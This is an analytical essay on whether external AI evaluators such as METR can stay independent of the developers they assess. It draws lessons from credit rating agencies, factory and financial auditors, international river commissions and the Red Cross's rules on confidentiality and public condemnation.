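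The effect was modest. In a summary of their research on bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase in ratings at about 20% of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974. A bias this small would be almost impossible to detect in a single report, and researchers could detect it only because two agencies had rated the same bonds.

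A higher rating may also be more accurate, because a company that pays an agency may share more private information with it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began charging issuers, and that their more optimistic ratings tended to predict higher profits. On this interpretation, S&P may have been too harsh on some borrowers before 1974 because it knew too little about them.

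This matters for AI because METR has often combined greater access with fairly reassuring conclusions. It may have become too friendly with developers, or it may have seen good evidence that outsiders haven't. Later events could help show which explanation is right. If an evaluator is reassuring because it knows more, the models it calls low-risk should cause less harm than other models.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have been suspicious, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. The agencies' familiarity with the companies apparently led to higher ratings without improving the agencies' predictions. Researchers can't yet run the same test on AI evaluators, because the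 evaluators have judged few models and the catastrophes they worry about haven't happened.

Ownership, like payment, can affect ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied a period when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which these two investors held important stakes, and the difference grew with the size and duration of the stake. Nobody owns shares in METR, so the closest equivalent is a donor who has invested in a developer. Such a donor has less control than a large shareholder but could still stop giving.

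Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an American rating agency that charges investors rather than issuers, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so they benefit if the rating goes up. An AI evaluator paid entirely by donors would likewise have a reason to please them, and a donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might prefer alarming results.

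### Inspections of supplier factories

Clothing brands and other large buyers often hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These auditors can miss lethal problems. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, weeks after auditors had certified the factory's working conditions.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed one large auditing company's records of nearly 17,000 inspections of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the inspection than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

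These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the inspectors at random or measured how many violations they missed. Suppliers that agree to pay may run better factories. A returning inspector may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the problems from the previous visit. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for everything a manager knows about a factory.

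There are good reasons to suspect that familiarity can make auditors miss problems, though. Short and colleagues argue that returning inspectors tend to look for the kinds of problems they found last time, and may also come to see things from the managers' point of view. Both can happen without a bribe or a conscious wish to help the managers. METR has now reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its staff may know where the company's arguments tend to be weak but overlook a new kind of weakness.

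If the evaluator were replaced every year, the new team would have to start again with each developer. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits just to get most of the relevant transcripts. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books and might do better with assignments longer than a year. An evaluator could instead keep some experienced staff and add others who have never worked with the developer.

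Friendly relations can also lead to improvements. In another study of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, when the auditors were highly trained, and especially when both applied. Anthropic's changes to its sabotage report during METR's review fit this pattern. A cooperative evaluator may therefore get more problems fixed even if it publishes fewer of them, but the public will find it harder to know which remain.

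Short and Toffel report in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they could sell other services to the company they are checking, and when they face more competition. The first condition applies to Accenture, which could sell other services to Anthropic. Competition could become a bigger problem as more evaluators enter the field, because a developer that dislikes one will find it easier to replace. More evaluators would still be useful if someone other than the developer chose between them.

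### Warnings that a company may fail

Financial auditors sometimes have to issue a going-concern warning, which is very close to condemning a release. Under American auditing rules, they must consider whether there is substantial doubt that the client can stay in business for about another year. If there is, they must say so in their report.

Auditors have two reasons to hesitate. The first is that the warning might cause the failure. A bank may refuse to renew a loan and suppliers may demand cash, so a company that could have recovered may run out of money. British banks' auditors faced an extreme version of this in the winter of 2008–09. Leaders of the largest accounting firms met a government minister to discuss whether the state would support the banks, then signed the banks' accounts without such warnings. A frank warning might have started a run on a bank, but investors reading the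 accounts did not know how much depended on those conversations.

The second reason is that the client may hire another auditor. Several studies have found that companies change auditors more often after a going-concern warning. An auditor that gives one therefore risks losing the client whether or not the company survives.

Auditors often give no warning before a company goes bankrupt. In a 2013 review of the research, Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reported that roughly 40–50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no going-concern warning in their last audit report. Lehman Brothers received a clean report in January 2008 and went bankrupt in September. Most warnings appear to be false alarms, since 80–90% of the companies that received one did not fail within the next year.

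Both figures can look worse than they are. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 troubled companies, of which 20 will go bankrupt within a year. The auditors warn 80 companies, including 10 of the 20:

| | Go bankrupt | Survive the year | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Not warned | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

These invented figures fit the pattern in the research. Half of the bankrupt companies had received no warning and almost 90% of the warned companies survived, yet a warned company was about eleven times as likely to fail as one without a warning. A warning can therefore be useful to someone deciding whether to lend money, even though most warned companies survive.

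The missing warnings also don't prove that auditors were protecting their fees. Companies can collapse suddenly, and an auditor working from January's information may have no good reason to expect it. In 2002, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between what American companies paid their auditors for non-audit services and whether the auditors gave them going-concern warnings. One likely explanation is that auditors also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation if a client fails without a warning. The fear that a warning will cause bankruptcy may be exaggerated too. Joseph Gerakos and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the warning itself made bankruptcy only slightly more likely.

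AI evaluators, like auditors, fear losing the client, but calling a model dangerous doesn't normally make it more dangerous. An auditor whose warning frightens lenders looks right if the company then fails. An evaluator's warning may instead prevent harm by persuading the developer to fix its model, and the evaluator may then seem to have overreacted.

An AI evaluator also risks much less by staying silent. A financial auditor has to consider in every audit whether the client will survive, and investors may sue if it ignores obvious signs of trouble. METR has no general duty to consider whether a developer should release a model, and few people would blame it if a model it hadn't condemned later caused harm. The auditor's duty also makes a warning seem less like a personal attack, because the auditor can tell an angry client that the rules required it. An evaluator that objects to a release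 can't say this, since it chose to object.

### Bias in people who think they are impartial

Auditors in Gujarat must have known that a reading they had never taken was false, but people can also lean towards a client while sincerely trying to be accurate. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied this less obvious problem in experiments published in 2010. Volunteers read the same information about a company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, while others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors had to value the company publicly and also give a private estimate, with a reward for accuracy.

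The sellers' auditors gave higher values than the buyers' auditors, in private as well as in public. The auditors apparently believed their biased estimates, because if they had only been trying to please their side, they should have stopped exaggerating once they were paid to be accurate.

Bazerman and his colleagues had also asked professional auditors to judge the accounting in several ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for somebody else. The difference appeared even though nobody was actually paying them to take the company's side and they would never meet its managers.

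These results suggest that evaluators that refuse fees can still be biased, because just being on someone's side shifted people's judgement. METR works alongside developers' staff, depends on their explanations and often wants them to succeed in making their systems safer. This could influence its researchers without their noticing, so they might sincerely but wrongly report that nobody had influenced them.

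But the experiments gave each auditor a side to represent, and METR tries not to represent one. Many of its staff also worry about AI risk, which could bias them in the opposite direction. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. One might affect how an evaluator interprets an ambiguous transcript, and the other might affect which risks it tests.

The two groups of researchers also point towards different remedies. Bazerman and his co-authors had argued that auditors can't remain impartial while deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try. Duflo and colleagues treated their experiment partly as a test of whether new incentives could overcome such ties, and many auditors did become more truthful. But the new system also stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, so the experiment doesn't show that bonuses for accuracy would correct the judgement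 of an auditor who still depended on the client.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not correct the bias and can make it worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Even a careful reader of METR's disclosures can't work out how much to adjust METR's conclusions, although the disclosures are far more detailed than those in the experiment and readers have more time to think.

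### The missing study of AI evaluators

No published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators report differently when a developer pays them, controls their access or can edit their text. Adan and colleagues recorded who controlled evaluators' resources, but that doesn't show what the evaluators would have reported with different backers. Comparing published reports doesn't answer the question either. METR's reports on Chinese and American models, for example, differ in the models, evidence and questions as well as in how involved the developers were.

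Researchers could run a simple experiment without access to any unreleased model. They could give professional evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts, telling a random half that the developer had hired them and would decide whether to invite them back, and the rest that they worked for a regulator. If the first group found less cause for concern, the difference would be evidence of bias, although a made-up relationship would influence evaluators less than years of working together.

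A field experiment closer to Gujarat's would need developers to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen. It would also need many more evaluations than the field now produces, because a few dozen organisations and a handful of leading developers can't provide a sample close to Gujarat's 473 factories. An effect as small as the one in bond ratings would probably go undetected.

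## How do river commissions stay neutral, and at what cost?

Research on auditors shows how payment can distort findings, but an outside body must also decide whether to give a verdict at all. River commissions have had to make that decision for more than a century. They study dams and canals planned by the governments that set them up, and a government that dislikes a report can stop cooperating.

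Countries that share a river often create a joint technical body because they don't trust each other's figures. Suppose an upstream country plans a dam and says it will reduce the flow at the border by 2%, while the downstream country calculates 15%. Each suspects the other of choosing convenient assumptions, so they can't discuss compensation or a better design. A joint body can measure the river with gauges that both countries accept and produce a single estimate.

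Most river commissions collect data and give advice, and some also receive notice of planned projects. Very few can approve or forbid a project, because a government that grants this power gives up some control over water inside its borders.

### The Mekong procedure

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam founded the Mekong River Commission in 1995 under the *Agreement on the Cooperation for the Sustainable Development of the Mekong River*. The commission has a council of ministers, a Joint Committee of senior officials, and a secretariat that does the technical work.

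A country that plans to use water from a tributary only has to notify the others. Diverting water from the main river out of the basin in the dry season requires their consent. A hydroelectric dam across the main river falls between the two and requires "prior consultation", which the Mekong River Commission's *Procedures for Notification, Prior Consultation and Agreement* (2003) sets out in steps:

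1. The country proposing the dam sends its plans and technical data to the secretariat.
2. The secretariat checks that the documents are complete and sends copies to the other three countries.
3. Those countries study the plans. They can ask for more information or a visit to the site, and the Joint Committee can ask the secretariat for a technical review.
4. Each country sends a written reply.
5. The Joint Committee tries to agree on the project and any conditions. It records the objections of any country that still has them.

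Prior consultation takes six months unless the committee extends it, and the proposing country may not start the project before the others have had a chance to discuss it. The agreement gives the other countries no "right to veto the use", but it also denies the proposing country a "unilateral right to use water" without considering their rights. It doesn't specify what happens if the others still object after six months and the proposing country wants to build.

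The rules also miss some of the harm that dams do. In the East-West Center's *From Transparent to Transparency* (2020), An Pich Hatda, then the commission's chief executive, explained that the rules focus on the dry season, when water is scarce. But the river carries most of its sediment in the wet season, and a dam blocks migrating fish all year. Dams on tributaries also trap sediment, but the rules require only notification for them.

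### The review of the Xayaburi dam

In September 2010, Laos submitted plans to the Mekong River Commission for the Xayaburi dam, the first on the main river below China. The commission's secretariat brought in outside specialists on fish and sediment, and produced its *Prior Consultation Project Review Report* (2011) the following March.

It found that the dam could affect between 23 and 100 species of fish, and the specialists thought the planned fish ladder wouldn't work. Fish longer than 150 cm were unlikely to get past the dam, so there was a strong possibility that the Mekong giant catfish would die out in the wild. Young fish drift downstream, and the slow water of the reservoir would stop many of them. The specialists didn't think any design could fix this.

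They also expected sediment to fill about 60% of the reservoir within 30 years, which would reduce the electricity it could generate. Lower outlets and regular flushing could limit the loss to about 30%, but would reduce power output somewhat in the short term. Xayaburi was one of six dams proposed for that stretch of river. Together, the six could reduce the yearly fish catch by about 66,000 tonnes and put the livelihoods of about 450,000 people at risk.

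The secretariat didn't say that Laos should not build the dam as designed, though a reader could easily conclude that. It left the project's finances to others and treated the resettlement of local villagers as a matter for Laos. It also listed gaps in the evidence and explained what the construction and electricity contracts should include if the dam went ahead. The secretariat published very damaging findings while staying neutral on whether to build the dam, just as an AI evaluator might stay neutral on whether to release a model.

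The other governments were less restrained. When the Joint Committee met on 19 April 2011, Vietnam recommended postponing all dams on the main river for at least ten years, according to VACNE's *Lower Mekong countries take prior consultation on Xayaburi project to ministerial level* (2011). Cambodia wanted a longer consultation and a full study of cross-border effects. Thailand also asked for more time and doubted the project was sustainable. Laos replied that harm to its neighbours was unlikely and that further studies would take much more than six months and still wouldn't satisfy everyone. The committee referred the matter to ministers.

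In December 2011 the ministers agreed that the river needed further study and decided to ask Japan for help, the BBC reported in *Laos' Mekong Xayaburi dam plan delayed again*. Laos had agreed to suspend construction in the meantime, but in November 2012 it abruptly announced that it would go ahead, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The broader study that grew out of the dispute was still unfinished in 2017, and the dam began commercial operation in October 2019.

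### What critics called a failure

The four countries couldn't agree on whether the consultation had ended. *Cambodia, Vietnam, and Donors Challenge Laos on Mekong Dams* (2013), a press release from the campaign group River Resource Hub, reports that Cambodia's delegates told a council meeting in January 2013 that it had never been completed and that Laos had misinterpreted the agreement. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported that no member was satisfied with the process. Lao officials considered it a slow intrusion on their country's sovereignty.

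Foreign donors were also unhappy. Deutsche Presse-Agentur (2013) reported that they were still worried about the dam and complained that the commission had not invited WWF, a conservation group that had attended its council meetings since 2001. The donors paid most of the commission's budget, but this evidently didn't free it to oppose Laos, because its four members still controlled what it could decide.

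The Nation's opinion article *Mekong diplomacy* argued that the commission was meant to stop individual countries from exploiting the river without restraint and had failed because it had no binding authority. Pham Tuan Phan, the commission's chief executive in 2017, rejected this view of its purpose in The Nation's *Mekong River Commission is striking balance between development and protection*. He called the commission "the best deal in town" and wrote that it was not a regulator and that its members still notified and consulted one another.

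Phan and Hatda pointed out that Laos and the developer had redesigned Xayaburi after the review and spent much more on moving fish and sediment past the dam. This is a real achievement for a body that can't compel anyone. But both men were defending an organisation they ran, and a redesign doesn't prove that the new equipment works. The 2011 specialists had warned that even their own proposals for fish passages were untested with so many fish and species. They had also objected that young fish wouldn't drift through a reservoir, a problem the redesign couldn't fix.

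The commission later became more openly neutral. Starting with the Pak Beng dam, it aimed for a joint statement asking Laos to make every effort to reduce the harm, without a decision for or against the project. Hatda thought the first consultation had gone wrong partly because it focused on whether the dam would have any impact, when every dam has some. Discussing improvements made agreement easier, but it also meant that the governments no longer used the process to ask whether Laos should build the dam at all. By April 2023, four more Lao dams had completed consultation.

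In 2010, consultants hired by the commission were blunter and recommended a ten-year moratorium on dams across the main river. Asked about this in The Third Pole's *Pointing out culprits of Mekong’s problems is not our mission* (2023), Anoulak Kittikhoun, then chief executive, said the advice came from independent consultants, not the secretariat. The members had several options and didn't choose that one. Hiring consultants let the commission publish the advice without adopting it, but also made the advice easier for governments to ignore.

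### China's absence

China controls the upper Mekong but isn't a member of the commission. It has been a "dialogue partner" since 1996, which means it holds regular talks with the commission but has no duty to submit its dams for consultation. For many years it shared water flow data only in the flood season. According to Kittikhoun, it agreed to share year-round data about two years before his interview.

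Without dry-season data from upstream, the commission can see that the river is unusually low but may not know how much water China is holding back. China can also share less data if it dislikes how the commission uses it. The commission depends on China for data much as AI evaluators depend on developers.

This may influence how the commission's leaders talk. Kittikhoun said that China and the commission largely agreed that climate change was the main cause of changes in the river's flow, though they increasingly recognised the role of dams. Asked about conflicting interpretations from Chinese and American organisations, he said the truth was "a bit of both". He added that identifying culprits was some people's mission but not the commission's. He also worried that countries might stop engaging if the commission policed them too much.

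His answer may have been accurate, but a chief executive who needs Chinese data would have reason to give it even if dams were clearly the main cause. The commission's technical work has been more direct. The 2011 review estimated that large Chinese dams would reduce the river's sediment by up to 45%, and said part of this loss had already occurred. A commission can therefore publish an unwelcome figure about a powerful neighbour while its leaders avoid blaming that neighbour in interviews.

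### Canada, the United States and the Garrison Diversion

The International Joint Commission shows that a neutral body can also advise against a project. Canada and the United States created it by treaty in 1909. It has three members from each country, even though the United States has far more people. The commissioners promise to act impartially rather than represent their governments. When all six vote, a majority needs at least one commissioner from each country.

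The commission can approve or refuse some projects, such as dams that raise the water level across the border. More often it investigates questions the governments refer to it and gives advice they are free to reject. The treaty lets either government refer a question alone, but in practice they do so together.

In 1975 they asked about the Garrison Diversion, an American plan to irrigate 250,000 acres in North Dakota with water from the Missouri River. About 75% of that land drained into rivers that flow to Canada, according to *The International Law Aspects of the Garrison Diversion Project*. Canadians feared that the runoff would carry pollution, along with fish and diseases from the Missouri that didn't exist in their waters. Pollution might be treated or diluted, but a foreign fish would be hard to remove once it had spread through Manitoba's lakes.

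A study board did the technical work in 1976, and the International Joint Commission then held public hearings. The commission's report, *Transboundary Implications of the Garrison Diversion Unit* (1977), covered the likely harm and possible ways to avoid it. It recommended that the United States not build the parts that could affect water flowing into Canada. According to the commission's own summary, construction of those parts should begin only if the two governments agreed that the biological risk had gone or no longer mattered.

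This is close to an AI evaluator condemning a release. But the commission objected only to some parts of the project, and only "at that time", and it said what would change its advice. The United States could continue with the rest without defying the commission.

Work on other parts continued, but the government halted construction in 1984 and appointed an American commission to reconsider the plan. It recommended a very different project, and in 1986 Congress cut back the irrigation. Canada's objections were only one reason. Americans were also arguing about wildlife, the purchase of farmland and whether the irrigation was worth its cost, and President Carter's administration had wanted to cut the project in 1977. The joint commission's advice therefore had powerful supporters in the United States, whereas Vietnam had no comparable allies in the Lao government.

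The report didn't damage the commission's standing. *The International Joint Commission*, a university thesis by Makepeace, even used the Garrison investigation to study why the commission had such a good reputation for resolving disputes.

But the commission usually can't investigate until both governments ask it to. *The International Joint Commission and Mid-continent Water Issues* describes several later disputes in the same region, including one over Devils Lake in North Dakota. The lake had no natural outlet and was flooding the land around it, so the state built one that drained towards Canada. Canada wanted a joint referral to the commission, but the United States didn't agree, and the outlet opened in 2005 without an investigation. A government that has seen the commission reach an unwelcome conclusion may avoid referring later disputes to it.

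Equal membership can also lead to silence. In 2018 the American commissioners wrote to the US State Department to complain that their Canadian colleagues were blocking a report on selenium, a pollutant that coal mines in British Columbia were releasing into a river that flows into Montana. People outside the commission and the government learned about the disagreement only because the letter became public. The two governments did not refer the problem to the commission until 2024.

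### The Indus treaty and its neutral expert

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since they signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960. The treaty gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if they meet detailed limits, such as how much water they can store.

The Indus Waters Treaty created the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from India and one from Pakistan. They exchange data, are supposed to meet at least once a year, and can inspect each other's projects. Each represents his own government, and the commission has no independent chair or staff, so it can announce a finding only if both commissioners agree. It is therefore useful for routine business but almost incapable of ruling on a serious dispute.

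Under the treaty, either country can ask for a neutral expert if the commissioners can't settle certain technical questions. The expert is an engineer, whom the World Bank appoints if the two governments can't agree on one. The expert's decision is binding. A court of arbitration handles other disputes.

In 2005 the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, to examine India's Baglihar dam. Two years later he allowed India to keep the large spillway gates that Pakistan opposed, but told it to lower the dam, reduce its storage by about 13%, and raise its turbine intakes. Both governments claimed success. Lafitte could give this verdict without seeming to join either side because the treaty already contained rules on dam design, whereas the Mekong agreement has no limit on how many fish a dam may kill. AI evaluators are closer to the Mekong commission because they lack agreed criteria.

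A binding procedure still depends on the parties taking part. On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". It accused Pakistan of supporting terrorism, which Pakistan denied. The treaty doesn't allow one country to suspend or leave it, and only another treaty between the two can end it. In June 2025 a court of arbitration ruled that India's announcement didn't remove the court's authority over a case about two other Indian dams. India had never recognised that court and rejected the ruling. A neutral expert also continued to consider a dispute over the same dams, but India stopped attending.

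The commission had no such option because it can't function with only one commissioner. When floods threatened Pakistan in August 2025, India sent warnings through its embassy. The information still reached Pakistan, but India could now choose what to share and when.

### The unpublished report on Ethiopia's Nile dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egypt gets most of its water from the Nile and feared the dam would reduce its supply. In May 2012, Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan set up a temporary panel of ten experts. Each country chose two, and the other four came from elsewhere, according to Nature Asia.

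The panel's members held six meetings, visited the site four times, and all signed a single report, as Ethiopia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2013) announced. That agreement was an important success, because each government should find it harder to dismiss the result as foreign propaganda when experts from rival countries agree on the facts. The panel completed the report on 31 May 2013 and gave it to the three governments, but they kept it confidential.

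Each side then gave the public the account that suited it. According to Horn Affairs (2013), Ethiopia's water ministry claimed that the report showed high benefits for all three countries and no significant harm to Egypt or Sudan. The ministry did mention that the panel had suggested further assessments. Egypt's state information service replied that the evidence Ethiopia relied on was either out of date or not detailed enough.

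In March 2014 the campaign group International Rivers published a leaked copy of the panel's report. According to International Rivers' *GERD Panel of Experts Report*, the panel found that construction began with incomplete studies and only a very basic analysis of downstream effects. Al-Monitor (2014), which also obtained a copy, described the report as particularly critical of Ethiopia's assessment. Ethiopia had apparently treated a lack of evidence of serious harm as evidence that there would be none.

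One of the three governments, left unnamed, had asked that the report not be published, according to the Infrastructure Consortium for Africa's *Nile dam study fails to stem the tide of Egyptian indignation*. All three could then make whatever claims they liked. The leak came too late to prevent this and didn't settle the argument. Lippincott (2014) reported that the dam's "Panel of Experts" had attacked the campaign group's summary, apparently meaning Ethiopia's national panel rather than the international one. The panels' similar names made it even harder for the public to know what the independent experts thought.

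If the panel had been free to publish a one-page summary on the day it finished, it could have corrected Ethiopia's claim without saying whether Ethiopia should build the dam. The panel only needed to say that nobody had studied the effects downstream well enough to rule out serious harm. Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025, still without a binding agreement with Egypt and Sudan on how to operate it.

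### Why some bodies speak

The four bodies differ in who belongs to them, who can start an investigation, who controls publication and how easily a country can leave:

| Body | Members | How an investigation starts | Who controls publication | Can a country leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mekong River Commission | Four governments; China is outside | A member submits a project | The commission, after governments comment on drafts | Yes, with a year's notice |
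| International Joint Commission | Three commissioners from each country | Both governments refer a question, in practice | The commission | Yes, with a year's notice |
| Permanent Indus Commission | One government commissioner from each country | Either country requests an inspection or a neutral expert | The governments, for the commission's own records | Not alone, but India stopped taking part |
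| Nile panel | Six experts from the three countries and four from elsewhere | The three governments agreed on one study | The governments | The panel was temporary |

A member's legal right to leave does little to explain whether a river commission speaks out. Canada and the United States can each leave theirs with a year's notice, yet it opposed an American project. India has no right to leave the Indus treaty on its own, but the treaty's commission rarely says anything in public. Laos could build the Xayaburi dam without leaving the Mekong commission, because it could complete the six-month consultation and then ignore the objections.

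Control over publication matters more. The Nile panel and the Mekong secretariat each found serious gaps in the evidence for a dam, but only the secretariat could publish its findings while governments were still discussing the project. It also matters who writes the report, because commissioners who have promised to be impartial can agree on bad news for one country, while two government representatives will normally disagree.

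Once a body is free to speak, the terms of its investigation determine how far it goes. Both governments had asked for advice about Garrison before anyone knew what it would be, so the United States couldn't easily complain when the commission gave it. The Mekong secretariat had a mandate to review the design of Xayaburi but not to decide whether Laos should build it. Lafitte gave a verdict on Baglihar because the treaty required one, and it specified which rules he had to apply.

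Four cases can't prove any of this, because the outcomes may depend on relations between the countries rather than on how the commissions were designed. Canada and the United States are rich allies with a long habit of cooperation and might have accepted frank advice even from a badly designed commission, while India and Pakistan might have ignored a well-designed one.

### Where the comparison with AI evaluators fails

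A river commission belongs to the countries it serves, including those that a dam might harm. The Mekong commission could stay neutral between its members because they were free to take sides themselves. Vietnam and Cambodia helped to found the commission, received the plans for the Xayaburi dam and could question Laos directly. When the secretariat declined to say whether Laos should build the dam, Vietnam, as a member, called for a ten-year delay.

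The people who might suffer from a dangerous AI model are not represented at METR or Apollo. They don't see the model before release or attend meetings with the developer. If an evaluator reports privately to OpenAI and gives no public verdict, nobody in Vietnam's position has read the report and can object. The evaluator's silence therefore harms the public more than the secretariat's did. Even a purely factual evaluation would be closer to the Mekong process if it also went to a government or another body that represented the public and could say no.

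A commission's members also can't easily replace it. Laos would need its three neighbours to agree on a new Mekong commission, but an AI developer can hire another evaluator. A commission has to be gentle partly because no higher authority can force a sovereign state to cooperate, whereas a government could require AI companies to accept an evaluator they didn't choose. Kittikhoun's warning that parties may walk away if a commission polices them will always apply on the Mekong, but it applies to AI evaluators only as long as the law lets developers refuse them.

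## How do the Red Cross, nuclear inspectors and the climate panel decide when to speak?

The Mekong agreement doesn't specify what the river commission should do when a member ignores its findings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also need governments' cooperation, but each has written rules about what it may say and who decides. The ICRC keeps its findings private and condemns a government only as a last resort. The IAEA's inspectors report facts and leave the verdict to a board of governments. The IPCC's scientists describe what different policies would do but don't recommend any.

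### Private findings and public condemnation

The ICRC is a private organisation based in Geneva, but the states that joined the Geneva Conventions gave it a mandate to help victims of armed conflict. Jakob Kellenberger, then its president, argued in *Speaking out or remaining silent in humanitarian work* (2004) that the ICRC is less free than an ordinary charity because treaties assign it particular tasks.

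One of the ICRC's main tasks is visiting prisoners. Its delegates look round the prison, talk to detainees without guards present, and discuss what they found with the people in charge. They also write a confidential report for the authorities. In 2003 they visited 469,648 detainees in about 80 countries, according to the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004).

A government has little reason to let outsiders into its prisons if they might tell newspapers what they saw. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* adds that officials talk more candidly in private, and that public criticism could endanger its staff and the people they help. Criticising one government could also make others less willing to allow visits.

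The ICRC doesn't promise unlimited silence, though. Under the rules it published in *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event* (2005), it keeps problems confidential in return for the authorities' commitment to act on its recommendations. If private talks fail, it can go further:

1. It raises the problem privately with the authorities responsible.
2. It privately asks other governments or organisations with influence over them to help.
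3. It says publicly that its talks with the authorities are going badly, without describing the violations in detail.
4. It publicly condemns specific violations of the law.

The ICRC condemns violations only if they meet four conditions:

- They are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Its delegates saw them, or reliable sources that it can check have established what happened.
- Private approaches have failed to stop them.
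- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

When the ICRC considers the interests of the people affected, it accepts a greater responsibility if it has witnessed very serious events that the public doesn't know about. AI evaluators are often in that position with unreleased models.

The ICRC's public complaints about failed talks are partly meant to stop people from mistaking its silence for approval. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that a developer hadn't responded adequately to its concerns about biological weapons, without revealing what the model had done.

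The ICRC also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government quotes part of it. Without that rule, a government could publish a paragraph praising a prison's kitchen and count on the ICRC to say nothing about beatings in the cells.

The ICRC speaks publicly only after private approaches fail, so it tends to speak when it has less access to lose. In June 2007 it publicly condemned Myanmar's military government for abuses that included forcing detainees to work as porters for the army. The government had blocked prison visits on the ICRC's usual terms since late 2005. The ICRC also became more outspoken about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict after its confidential talks with the Israeli authorities broke down, according to Swissinfo's *ICRC breaks silence over Middle East*.

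An AI evaluator would find this order harder to follow. The ICRC can press a government for months, but an evaluator may have only a few days before a model's release. If it waited until every private approach had failed, it would often condemn the model only after the public had started using it.

### The appeal of October 1942

By the summer of 1942, senior ICRC officials knew that Nazi Germany was murdering Europe's Jews. According to *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 speech by François Bugnion, one of the organisation's directors, the ICRC drafted a public appeal about the conduct of the war. The draft covered four subjects: the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, the treatment of some prisoners of war, and the deportation and massacre of civilians. The genocide was at most part of the last subject.

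The committee discussed the draft on 14 October 1942 and decided not to issue it. Even its strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. Others feared it would endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war or embarrass Switzerland. Philipp Etter, who belonged to both the committee and the Swiss government, helped persuade the others to drop it.

The ICRC protested privately instead, but mainly through delegates who couldn't reach the people in power. Its leaders didn't make high-level approaches for the victims until the summer and autumn of 1944.

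The ICRC's fear for prisoners of war resembles an evaluator's fear of losing future access, but the ICRC had a much stronger reason to stay silent. It was already helping those prisoners, and Germany could have ended that help. Nobody can know whether Germany would have done so, or whether an appeal would have saved anyone.

In 1997 the ICRC's director of archives called its silence about the Holocaust "the heart of the moral failure", according to JTA's *Red Cross official apologizes for group's stance in Holocaust* (1997). Bugnion thought the ICRC's timid private protests were an even worse failing than the lack of a public protest.

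In *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (2006), the ICRC's governing assembly wrote that the organization's wartime leaders had considered only limited relief work and a public condemnation, which they felt unable to make. They had neglected the option of putting determined, sustained pressure on the leaders of Germany and its allies, some of whom were less fanatical than the Nazis. The assembly thought the ICRC should have tried this even if it doubted that pressure would work.

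An AI evaluator that has ruled out public criticism could make a similar mistake. It might mention a serious danger to its technical contact at the developer and consider its duty done, even though that person has no say over the release. Private advice is more likely to work if it reaches the chief executive or the board.

A later ICRC policy document (2013) also rejects one of the arguments from 1942. In exceptional cases, the ICRC may now denounce major violations even if it has no hope of a practical result.

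### The leaked report on Iraq

On 7 May 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* published long excerpts from a confidential ICRC report on prisoners held by American-led forces in Iraq. In February the ICRC had given the report to Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, and General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior American commander. The report was based on visits between March and November 2003, and the ICRC had raised the same concerns repeatedly during that time.

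The ICRC's director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, confirmed that some of the treatment was "tantamount to torture" and part of a broader pattern. But he was unhappy about the leak, because the ICRC depends on confidentiality to get into prisons around the world.

The ICRC's private criticism had some effect, since delegates on later visits saw signs that the authorities had dealt with some of the material problems. But months of complaints hadn't forced the authorities to confront the worst abuse. The public learned about that in late April 2004, when the broadcaster CBS showed photographs taken by soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison. The photographs caused a worldwide scandal within days.

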